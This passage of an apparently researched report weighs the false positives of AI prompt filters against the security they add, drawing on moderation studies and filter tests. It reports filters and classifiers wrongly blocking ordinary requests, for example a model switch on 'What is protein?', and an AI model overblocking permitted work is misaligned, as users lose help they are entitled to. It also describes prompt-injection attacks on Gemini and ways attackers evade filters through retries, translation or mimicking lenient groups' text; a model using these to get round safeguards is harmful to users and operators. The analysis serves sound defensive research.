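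An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent client work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access with the US government. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data. The programme leaves the biology filters in place, but a separate one gives life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards.

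Under these rules, students, freelance testers and new firms seem likely to struggle to get access. Students on the free plan can't apply. Those on a paid plan can apply for Defense access, but they need security work to describe. They can't get Red Team access as individuals, although a university can apply as an organisation. Independent researchers are also eligible for Defense access, but by default it covers only their own research, so a freelance tester with paying clients needs further approval. A new firm may have skilled staff but lack the required year of registration.

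An applicant's location can also matter. According to an October version of Anthropic's page, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The page doesn't list eligible countries, so applicants abroad can't easily tell in advance whether their location will be a problem.

There is little evidence on who gets access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that access to its strongest security models began with a small group of organisations in April. Several security companies have since announced that they joined the verification programme, including Cycode, Mondoo (Münch, *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*) and ArmorCode (SecurityBrief). These announcements can't show what share of members are companies, because a company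 gains publicity from announcing its membership and a student would have little reason to do so. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish its acceptance rates by country or type of applicant.

Approved members of the programme can also report a suspected false positive through a special form, and Anthropic's staff will review the specific block, according to a September email from the company that a customer posted online (Anthropic, 2026).

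### Does complaining work?

Technical users may be better placed than other groups to get a filter changed, because many of them pay, have an audience and understand what happened to them. This is a hypothesis, and its best support is the case of the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (Willison, 2026). Two days after the launch, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). A very small group had quickly won a change, though Anthropic kept the restriction itself.

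Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users of the next version, Fable 5.1, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Commercial pressure may also have contributed to this change. One company's founder told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, and Axios described the release as an effort to keep customers.

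Other evidence suggests that complaints may matter less. Anthropic said at launch, before most of the complaints, that it would reduce false positives, so it might have made the same changes without them. The August update did more for people with everyday health questions than for professional biologists. When security professionals and the US government wanted different things in June, the model came back with an additional classifier. Astroware also seems to have found and reduced its guard model's bias against non-Latin scripts without any public outcry, so complaints aren't the only way to get a fix.

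A fair comparison would require records of how operators respond when other groups complain, and hardly any exist, perhaps because those users can't tell what went wrong. Fable 5's users saw a notice when a classifier sent their request to another model, whereas the refusal in NVIDIA's example includes no explanation.

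## What has content moderation done to people it wrongly flagged?

Social media companies have the longest record of what happens to people who are flagged by mistake, because they were flagging posts automatically long before AI companies began filtering prompts. They mostly use harm classifiers, keyword lists, user reports and human reviewers, so their error rates are weak evidence about anomaly-based filters. How false positives affect people and how people react are more likely to be similar.

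When a public post is wrongly removed, followers may notice and campaigners can collect examples, but usually only the user sees a refused prompt. A user whose prompt is refused loses help rather than an audience, and may be able to get that help elsewhere. Platforms also usually offer an appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a parliamentary question. Anthropic's form for reporting suspected false positives is a much narrower remedy because it is for verified professionals.

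### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into about two weeks of violence, including Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes. Civil society groups complained that Facebook and Instagram were restricting Palestinian speech. The platforms' owner, now called Meta, commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy and business network. BSR published it in September 2022.

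BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed posts or penalised accounts more often in Arabic than in Hebrew, relative to the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine. Its systems also proactively detected potentially rule-breaking posts at a much higher rate in Arabic, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta missed more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew, although some Israeli users also lost posts by mistake.

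A per-user comparison doesn't give a false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted more about the conflict, they could have had more posts wrongly removed even if the error rate per post was the same. BSR had no data on how common rule-breaking posts were in each language, and it published no rates because Meta's data was not reliable enough for formal disclosure. Its conclusion also draws on individual cases and interviews, so the direction of the gap has reasonable support, but its size can't be determined.

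BSR asked Meta to investigate two possible causes. The Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. These problems can reinforce each other because the classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions.

Some of the inequality came from Meta's rules, and a more accurate classifier would not have fixed it. Meta based part of its dangerous organisations policy on US terrorist lists and made no exception for praising Hamas in its role as the government of Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rule when discussing local politics, and the penalties were severe.

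Meta also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results days after Israeli police had entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. A worker in Meta's outsourced operations had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, and added the hashtag to a blocklist.

Meanwhile, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to keep up. An AI company that relies on people to check flagged prompts could have the same problem in a crisis.

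### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2025) counts 16 as fully implemented and one as in progress, and plans no further action on the other four. The main changes that affect false positives appear in that update and in earlier ones from Meta (2023) and Meta (2024):

| Problem | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced staff could add words to blocklists | Meta's internal experts must approve additions | By September 2022 |
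| A second strike could stop a Facebook user from posting | This restriction now starts at the seventh strike | February 2023 |
| The ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations was too broad | Meta now bans "glorification" and removes some unclear references without a strike | 2024 |
| Posts could go to reviewers who didn't know the dialect | A system detects the Arabic dialect and prioritises suitable reviewers | November 2024 |

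The change to strikes is particularly relevant to AI companies that count flags per account. A few false positives now do less harm to a user, even though the classifiers are no more accurate. Under the old rule, two false strikes could have stopped a Facebook user from posting.

Meta launched the dialect system more than two years after BSR's report. It says it expects fewer errors but gives no error rates from before or after the launch. It also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for strikes, citing other priorities. In 2024, as part of a project to track hate speech by target group, Meta was exploring ways to measure whether its products worked differently for people of different races. It dropped the project in 2025.

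Meta had launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew by September 2022. But soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because of a lack of data, according to a Middle East Institute article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *Israel and Palestine*, a statement by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, said that Meta was still removing too much Palestine-related content two years after BSR's report.

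### Who reports losing posts and accounts

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed 909 American adults. In the past year, 29% said a social media site had taken down their content for reasons they disagreed with, and 12% said the same about their account.

| Respondents | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
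| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | – | 16% |
| White | – | 10% |

The difference between Black and white respondents in content removals was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, income, politics and other factors, transgender people had about three times the odds of losing content and four times the odds of losing an account. Black people had about 2.5 times the odds of white people of losing an account.

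The researchers analysed 207 people's descriptions of what had been removed. All of them had lost content or an account. They were conservative, transgender or Black, and some belonged to more than one of these groups.

- Of 70 conservatives, 14 had lost posts containing clearly false information, and 13 had lost posts about Covid-19.
- Of 66 transgender people, 14 had lost posts as "adult" content although the posts seemed to follow the rules. One said a site had flagged pictures of their cats as sexual.
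- Of 100 Black people, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

The researchers concluded that most of the conservatives' posts had broken the rules, while many of the transgender and Black respondents' posts had followed them or fallen into a grey area. An operator who compared only how often each group was flagged would miss this difference.

All of this rests on people's own accounts. The researchers couldn't see the posts or confirm the removals, so they used people's descriptions to judge whether the posts broke the rules. The researchers describe themselves as politically liberal, which could have influenced those judgements, although some cases were clear. The surveys took place in the United States in autumn 2020, when Covid-19, the election and protests against racism dominated the news. About 23% of the people who had lost content thought that another user acting as a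 moderator had removed it, so many removals may not have been automated.

Haimson and colleagues cite a press report that Facebook researchers in 2019 tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Under these rules, Black users were 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts. Managers reportedly halted the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

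### Four languages with little training data

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages in South America. The series began with Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, compared all four studies, which included a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. These are the shares who said that a platform had removed or restricted their content:

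| Study | Reported a removal or restriction |
|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% |
| Quechua | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% |

These aren't false positive rates either, because some of the content may have broken the rules. The differences may also reflect politics and what people posted. Tamil users often suspected that platforms were trying to silence them, while Kiswahili users most often said they had broken the platform's rules. Some people in the Quechua study posted only in Spanish.

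The interviews help explain how errors happen. Moderators had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about 30 to 40 seconds each in an eight-hour shift. A Tunisian moderator might receive posts from the Gulf, in a less familiar dialect. Some moderators reviewed Tamil posts in machine-translated English without knowing what the original language was. One company sometimes translated Quechua into Spanish for review, which surprised language technology researchers, who didn't think the tools for this were ready.

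The researchers interviewed for the study also said that training data did not represent how people write online. It contained little romanised Arabic or text that mixes Arabic with other languages, and much of the Tamil came from formal sources such as government documents.

Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua because platforms often left it unmoderated, but this also meant that abuse in Quechua stayed up. Guard models had a similar problem with romanised Hindi. Their false positive rate was low, but they were very poor at detecting harmful content.

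In the most recent of these studies, Sabadin and colleagues blame both wrongful flags and missed abuse on systems' reliance on wording. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for the two problems comes from different groups of people. Meta's errors in 2021 fit the argument only partly. Wrongful removals were more common in Arabic, while more abuse went undetected in Hebrew because Meta lacked Hebrew software.

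### Lost reach, lost income and leaving

One wrongful removal can affect a person's later posts. BSR found that false strikes made accounts harder to find or pushed their posts lower in other people's feeds. Meta told users about the first penalty but not the second. A successful appeal removed the strike, but people who hadn't appealed kept it.

People can also lose access because of what others do. When WhatsApp acted against groups linked to terrorist organisations, it disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics by mistake, and restored them after learning of the error. OpenAI's policy of sometimes suspending a whole organisation when it can't identify the individual user creates a similar risk.

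There is less evidence about lost income. Haimson and colleagues cite research showing that frequent removals can cause substantial losses for sex workers and others who find work through social media, but did not measure income themselves. In *Study*, a University of Michigan article about later work by Haimson's group, Hindi (2024) says that removals affect the livelihoods of transgender and nonbinary users.

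Some people leave the service. One respondent told Haimson and colleagues that after Facebook removed a post about racism, "I found a safer platform." It is hard to know how common this is, because surveys of frequent users miss people who have quit. Others stay but keep a second account in case they lose the first.

### When people disguise their words

Many people respond to removals by changing how they write. Elswah and colleagues found that Maghrebi Arabic users replaced letters with numbers, wrote Arabic without its usual dots, or used a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Some Tamil users added asterisks, put spaces between characters or reordered them. English speakers write "unalive" when discussing suicide.

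These disguises may help against a keyword list, but some make text look more unusual to an anomaly-based filter. Suppose a message has 120 characters and 25 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. If the writer disguises four words with numbers and symbols, and each then takes six tokens instead of one, the message has 45 tokens, or about 2.7 characters per token. That is below the threshold of 2.92 that Zychlinski and Kainan found best for GPT-4o's tokenizer, so their filter would treat the message as a cipher.

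Putting spaces between the letters of a word can also make a short message lose its exemption from a filter. NVIDIA's first perplexity check skips messages of 20 words or fewer, counting words by the spaces between them. If someone spaces out the letters of three eight-letter words in a ten-word message, the software counts 31 words and no longer skips it. The added spaces probably raise the message's perplexity as well.

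A person whose messages pass through both a harm classifier and an anomaly-based filter can get trapped between the two. The harm classifier flags a harmless message, so the person disguises the word that seems to have caused the problem, and the anomaly-based filter then flags the disguise. If the refusal gives no reason, the person may assume the word is still recognisable and disguise it further, which raises the anomaly score again. Writing the word normally would get past the anomaly-based filter, but the harm classifier would flag the message again.

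The operator could make this worse by adding flagged messages of this kind to a classifier's training data as examples of attacks. It has a reason to do so, because attackers also use numbers and symbols to hide words. But if some of the messages came from harmless users, the classifier would learn to flag their spelling too.

Nobody seems to have measured this loop in an AI filter, and it may be weaker than on social media. People have less reason to disguise words in a private chat, and most want the chatbot to understand them. Popular disguises can also become less surprising to a model once they appear often enough in its training data, and "unalive" may already be fairly predictable. But a person can still trigger the filter by pasting in someone else's disguised post and asking for a translation.

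### What platforms must publish about their errors

According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Most must report once a year, but platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, says accuracy figures must also cover each official EU language, even those with few users on the platform.

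Companies used to file these reports in different formats and with different categories. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, this made it practically impossible to compare platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore introduced a common machine-readable format. The rules took effect in July 2025 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025), and the first reports in this format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

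One example of these reports is *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) from Snap, which runs Snapchat. It consists of eleven data files, including one on automated systems, one on appeals and repeat offenders, and one on moderation staff. About a month later, Snap replaced it with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), so anyone comparing platforms has to check which version they are using.

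Companies have been slow to report by language. Checkstep cites a May 2026 study that found only four of eight companies met the language requirements, and only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. Checkstep sells a solution to this problem, so it has an interest in drawing attention to it.

Error rates reported in a common format can still mean different things. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 20,000. It could report an error rate of 2% of removals or 40% of appeals. Neither figure includes mistakes that nobody appealed, which may be especially common among people who can't read the appeal form.

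The share of removals that were wrong also differs from the false positive rate. Suppose users post a million harmless posts in each of two languages, and the platform wrongly removes 0.1% of them, or 1,000 per language. If it also correctly removes 9,000 harmful posts in the first language and 1,000 in the second, 10% of removals are wrong in the first and 50% in the second. The reported error rate is five times as high in the second language, although users who post harmless content face the same risk in both.

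Reporting by official EU language would also miss many of the groups discussed here. Arabic, Tamil and Quechua aren't official EU languages, and a single figure for English would not show how a system treats African American English. A European platform could therefore have the problem BSR found in Arabic without it appearing in these figures.

It is unclear whether any comparable duty covers AI chat services. The Digital Services Act applies to intermediary services, such as platforms that host users' posts. A chatbot that writes its own answers to private prompts doesn't easily fit that description, though one that searches the web may be closer to a search engine, which the law does cover. Even if the law applied, regulators would have to decide whether refusing a prompt or switching to a weaker model counts as content moderation.

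## How much security do these filters buy for the false positives they cause?

Perplexity filters catch most gibberish attacks but very few fluent ones, as Alon and Kamfonas' tests showed. The security a filter adds therefore depends on which kind of attack people use, and it has to be weighed against the number of harmless prompts the filter flags.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack at a fixed false positive rate. In their set-up, an attacker hides instructions in an email to make Gemini send the attacker the user's passport number while summarising the user's inbox. Three programs generated these instructions. Beam Search added strings of random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP wrote readable text.

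With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, a perplexity filter caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model. Scoring the emails in windows of 20 tokens raised Beam Search detection to about 90% at the same false positive rate. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited readable jailbreaks on other models and found that a perplexity filter flagged none in 3,000 trials.

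The detection rates for gibberish probably overstate the protection, because an attacker can generate many strings and keep the one that works. Shi and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.0, with the perplexity filter again set to a 1% false positive rate, and reported how often each program's best attack succeeded.

| Attack | No filter | With filter | With filter, attack optimised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
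| Beam Search (gibberish) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The filter made almost no difference to the best gibberish attack, but it could still have a high detection rate. If a filter independently has a 75% chance of catching each string, an attacker with ten strings has a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

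Two of the three search programs did worse when they optimised their attacks against the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can give the search program a poor signal. This doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker can use the attacks that the program found without the filter.

Shi and colleagues also warn that a single threshold may not suit every topic. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a filter may produce many false positives on them. The researchers did not measure how many. Their harmless sample consisted of spam emails, so the 1% rate is weak evidence of how often a filter would flag a programmer whose messages are full of code.

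### A rule for weighing the costs

A filter is worth running if the harm it prevents by catching attacks exceeds the cost of the harmless prompts it flags. The number of harmless prompts flagged for each attack caught is

(1 − a) × f ÷ (a × d)

where a is the share of prompts that are attacks, f is the false positive rate and d is the detection rate. Multiplying this number by the average cost of a false positive gives the price of catching one attack.

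Suppose that 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack and a filter detects 25% of attacks. Out of a million prompts, it catches 250 attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49,950 harmless prompts, or about 200 per attack caught. For a group with a false positive rate of 15%, it flags about 600 per attack caught, assuming attacks are equally common among that group's prompts. If each false positive wastes two minutes, users lose nearly seven hours for each attack caught at the lower rate and 20 hours at the higher one.

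Most of these inputs are guesses. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of prompts that are attacks. If it were 1 in 10,000, there would be about 2,000 false positives per attack caught, and about 6,000 for the group with the higher false positive rate. The 25% detection rate is roughly what windowed perplexity averaged in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests. The 5% false positive rate is the target they set, although the filter exceeded it on real users' prompts. The group's 15% rate and the two minutes are hypothetical.

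The mix of attacks matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a filter has a 1% false positive rate, catches 90% of gibberish attacks and misses all fluent ones, roughly as in Google's test with 20-token windows. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack and every attack is gibberish, the filter flags about 11 harmless prompts per attack caught. That rises to about 110 if only a tenth of attacks are gibberish, and to about 1,100 if only a hundredth are. Attackers who learn about the filter will presumably switch to fluent attacks, so the ratio will rise even if the filter doesn't change.

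Blocking an attack also prevents less harm than the attack could do, because the chatbot might have refused the request anyway, and the attacker can try again with different wording.

An operator who applies the rule to all users together will barely notice a badly affected group. If 5% of prompts come from people with a false positive rate of 15%, and everyone else's rate is 5%, the average number of harmless prompts flagged per attack caught rises only from 200 to 220. The filter could satisfy the rule for users as a whole but fail it for that group.

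### What trained classifiers cost

Anthropic has published much lower rates for some of its trained harm classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original system refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to look for jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

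| Design | Real traffic flagged | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues recommend the last design for production. Testers found only one serious jailbreak in it in about 198,000 attempts, so its lead over the two designs above it could be due to chance. But all three were more secure than the first design and flagged less traffic, so better detection doesn't always require more false positives.

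At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million queries produce at most 500 false positives, about a hundredth of the number in the worked example. This comparison is biased in the classifier's favor because the classifier covers only a narrow set of subjects, while a perplexity filter can catch a gibberish attack whatever the attacker is asking for.

The average also obscures differences between users. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions. A chemist who asks questions like those in GPQA could therefore be flagged about 70 times as often as the average for real traffic. Larger classifiers had lower false positive rates on both sets at the same level of security, which suggests that the smaller ones were less accurate on the harder chemistry because of their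 limited ability.

Cunningham and colleagues report one false positive rate, 0.05%, for all traffic and don't compare languages. No developer appears to have published production false positive rates by language, so it is unknown whether the rate is the same for Hindi speakers.

In a newer method, the chatbot assesses each conversation after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Google's perplexity filter caught no readable attacks at the same false positive rate. However, the two tests used different data, and the self-assessments were compared with the stronger classifier's judgments, which may be wrong.

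Trained classifiers can also produce a great many false positives. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, but Fable's classifiers covered much broader subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though it later got a normal answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch happened on 100% of tasks in one benchmark, ProgramBench.

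In Shi and colleagues' tests of Gemini 1.5, a general safety classifier used to detect hidden instructions flagged 82% of harmless email summaries with Flash and 31% with Pro, perhaps because it had been trained to find offensive content and the harmless emails were spam. When asked whether an email contained an attack, Gemini itself caught most attacks of all three kinds, with false positive rates of 0% and 2%. An operator who replaces a perplexity filter with a classifier built for another task could easily make things worse.

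### Arguments for accepting the false positives

The main argument for accepting false positives is that a few severe harms can outweigh many small refusals. Anthropic makes this argument about biology, where its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Such a person can disguise the work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore has its classifier block some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

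Filters can be worth their false positives even if very few of the attacks they catch would have led to a disaster. Suppose that one in 100,000 would have, and that the filters cause 200 false positives per attack caught. They would then cause 20 million false positives for each disaster they prevent. If each false positive takes two minutes to deal with, that is about 670,000 hours, or 330 years of full-time work. That is a lot of time, but most people would accept it to prevent a disaster that would kill thousands.

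The argument is much weaker for a perplexity filter, because the filter has to catch the attacks that matter, and someone capable of building a biological weapon can presumably also write a readable prompt. If this lowers the chance that a caught attack would have led to a disaster to one in 100 million, false positives would use up 330,000 years of work for each disaster prevented.

Some refusals also have significant consequences. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Research like this can look dangerous, and if a filter denies a scientist useful help with it, patients may eventually be worse off.

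A second argument is that no layer of defence has to be perfect. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak that works across many requests, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. Google's results show how combining layers can help. In one test, the TAP attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 after the model was trained to ignore hidden instructions. A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information had reduced TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, and the warning and the training together reduced it to 6.2%.

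But a layer of defense helps only if it stops attacks that the others miss. The same training cut the success rate of Beam Search, the gibberish attack, from 98.6% to zero in that test and from 74.8% to 4.2% in another. A perplexity filter in front of Gemini 2.5 would therefore mostly catch attacks that would fail anyway, and it would still produce just as many false positives. It could be more useful in front of a model without such training.

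False positives add up across layers too. Five filters that each wrongly flag 1% of prompts will together wrongly flag 4.9% if any one filter can block a prompt and the filters' errors are independent. Cunningham and colleagues' final system partly avoids this by averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier, so a low score from one can offset a mildly suspicious score from the other.

People also argue that attackers will look for the least guarded language, so a filter shouldn't be lenient with any of them. Shi and colleagues translated TAP's attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74% of the attacks less successful, including most of the strongest ones, but it improved some of the weaker ones, especially in Chinese. So switching languages sometimes helps an attacker, but the test was small and covered widely spoken languages, not the ones with the least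 safety training.

The risk is a good reason to detect attacks in every language, but it doesn't justify flagging prompts just because their language is unusual. Doing so inconveniences speakers of that language without separating attacks from harmless prompts.

### Arguments against unequal false positives

One objection is that false positives harm people who didn't choose to take that risk. A blocked chatbot user can try another service, but someone whose email is discarded by an assistant because of how it is written may never find out. Victims of attacks didn't choose their risk either, so the objection doesn't justify running no filter at all. It still matters who gets wrongly flagged, because a group with three times the false positive rate doesn't get three times the protection.

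The burden of these filters can fall heavily on a small group, most clearly technical users. Anthropic's estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was that Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests or more. The safeguard reacted to subject matter, so the estimate isn't evidence about how filters affect dialect speakers.

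Another objection is that ordinary users can't adapt to a filter the way attackers can. In Google's tests, a program that automatically tried hundreds or thousands of versions could generate a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. A person with a harmless question usually has only one version of it, and may not know why it was blocked.

A false positive can be hard to get past even when the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the current Fable 5.2, suggests editing the message and trying again. But the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause the block. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger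 another switch.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The categories are biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model. The company says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but a person whose harmless biology question is blocked is still charged for it.

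Clearer explanations would help users adapt, but they could also help attackers. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard on AI development partly because attackers can probe a visible one, and because a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff". Openness about perplexity filters carries less risk because attackers already know that readable text gets through. It would also help the many harmless users who don't know that unusual text can cause a refusal.

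The last objection is that the groups with the most false positives may also get the least protection. If so, they lose both convenience and safety. The best evidence is that harm classifiers were much worse at telling hateful messages from harmless ones in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in English.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers a partial explanation for languages with little training data. It tested a method that uses a classifier to detect harmful prompts and then changes the chatbot's activations to make it refuse them. Both the harmful prompts that the chatbot still answered and the harmless ones that it newly refused tended to lie close to the classifier's threshold, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. In most of Qwen's remaining failures, however, the classifier correctly flagged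 the prompt but the chatbot answered anyway.

Nobody seems to have tested this objection on a perplexity filter, which would take harmless prompts and attacks in the same language.

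## Which changes make the burden smaller or more equal?

Some remedies reduce false positives for everyone, while others shift them between groups or reduce them by missing more attacks. Researchers have tested several remedies on systems that screen prompts, but they have almost never measured the effects on the groups these systems probably flag most, so the case for a remedy often depends on reasoning about how it works.

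### A stricter threshold set on real traffic

The simplest remedy is to calibrate the threshold on real users' prompts and aim for a lower false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues compared targets of 5% and 1%. These are the results for windowed perplexity, with detection averaged over twelve families of attacks:

| Model | Attacks caught, 5% target | Attacks caught, 1% target | Actual false positive rate, 1% target |
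|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.2% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral | 21.3% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna | 12.1% | 8.5% | 1.6% |

The filter lost roughly 30% to 40% of its detections, but on every model it caught at least as large a share of the SAA gibberish attacks as before. Some of the lost detections were probably luck, because a filter that flags 5% of all prompts will catch about 5% of fluent attacks even if it can't tell them from harmless prompts.

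A stricter threshold suits a perplexity filter better than most other detectors, because the attacks the filter is good at catching score far above ordinary text. The same change lowers other detectors' detection rates more. On Llama 3, for example, MTK's average detection rate fell from 74% to 17%.

The burden remains unequal, however. In the earlier example, where a group's scores are one standard deviation higher than the majority's, reducing the majority's false positive rate from 5% to 1% lowers the group's from 26% to 9%.

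### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An operator could give each group its own threshold, so that the filter flags the same share of each group's harmless prompts, such as 1%. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) presents a method that learns such thresholds from a classifier's output alone, so an operator could add them to an existing system without retraining it.

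Making false positives more equal can make detection less equal. In an example with the same two groups, the majority's harmless prompts have an average score of 0, and the smaller group's have an average of 1. Gibberish attacks have an average score of 3, with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of which group's style the attacker uses for the rest of the prompt.

| Rule | False positives, majority | False positives, smaller group | Attacks caught, majority's style | Attacks caught, smaller group's style |
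|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 2.33 | 1% | 9.2% | 75% | 75% |
| Thresholds of 2.33 and 3.33 | 1% | 1% | 75% | 37% |
| One threshold of 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 37% | 37% |

Separate thresholds equalise the false positive rates, but the filter then catches only 37% of attacks written in the smaller group's style. An attacker outside that group could get the lenient threshold by surrounding a gibberish string with machine-translated text, which would raise their chance of getting past the filter from 25% to 63% per attempt.

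Once most attackers have switched to the minority's style, the strict threshold for the majority catches few attacks but still flags 1% of the majority's harmless prompts. The operator would do better to use a threshold of 3.33 for everyone, which catches just as many of the attacks in the minority's style and nearly eliminates the majority's false positives.

This result depends on attacks scoring the same in both styles. That is realistic for a windowed filter, because a window full of gibberish contains none of the surrounding language. When a filter scores whole prompts, however, the surrounding words also affect the attack's score. If those words raise the score by one standard deviation, separate thresholds catch 75% of attacks in both styles, so an attacker gains nothing by switching styles.

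Some evidence suggests that an attacker can exploit the choice of language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They translated only the user's request. One small guard, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught 54% of unsafe actions when the request was in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer when it was in Amharic. These guards are harm classifiers, and no operator had given Amharic a lenient threshold. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest, but did not test, per-language thresholds for guards that block too much.

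Separate thresholds also require the operator to know which group a prompt belongs to. Language identification makes mistakes, particularly with short, romanised or mixed text. For African American English, choosing a threshold by dialect would come close to guessing the user's race. Shekhar and colleagues note that in many settings, such as employment, the law forbids using a protected trait to make a decision.

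*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes ways to set thresholds for software that detects faked images of faces. One version sets a threshold for each demographic group, which requires a group label for every image it judges. Another avoids this by sorting images into clusters by similarity and setting a threshold for each cluster. A prompt filter could have clusters for code, very short messages or romanised text, without anyone recording who wrote them. But attackers could imitate prompts in the most lenient cluster, and nobody seems to have tried this method on prompts.

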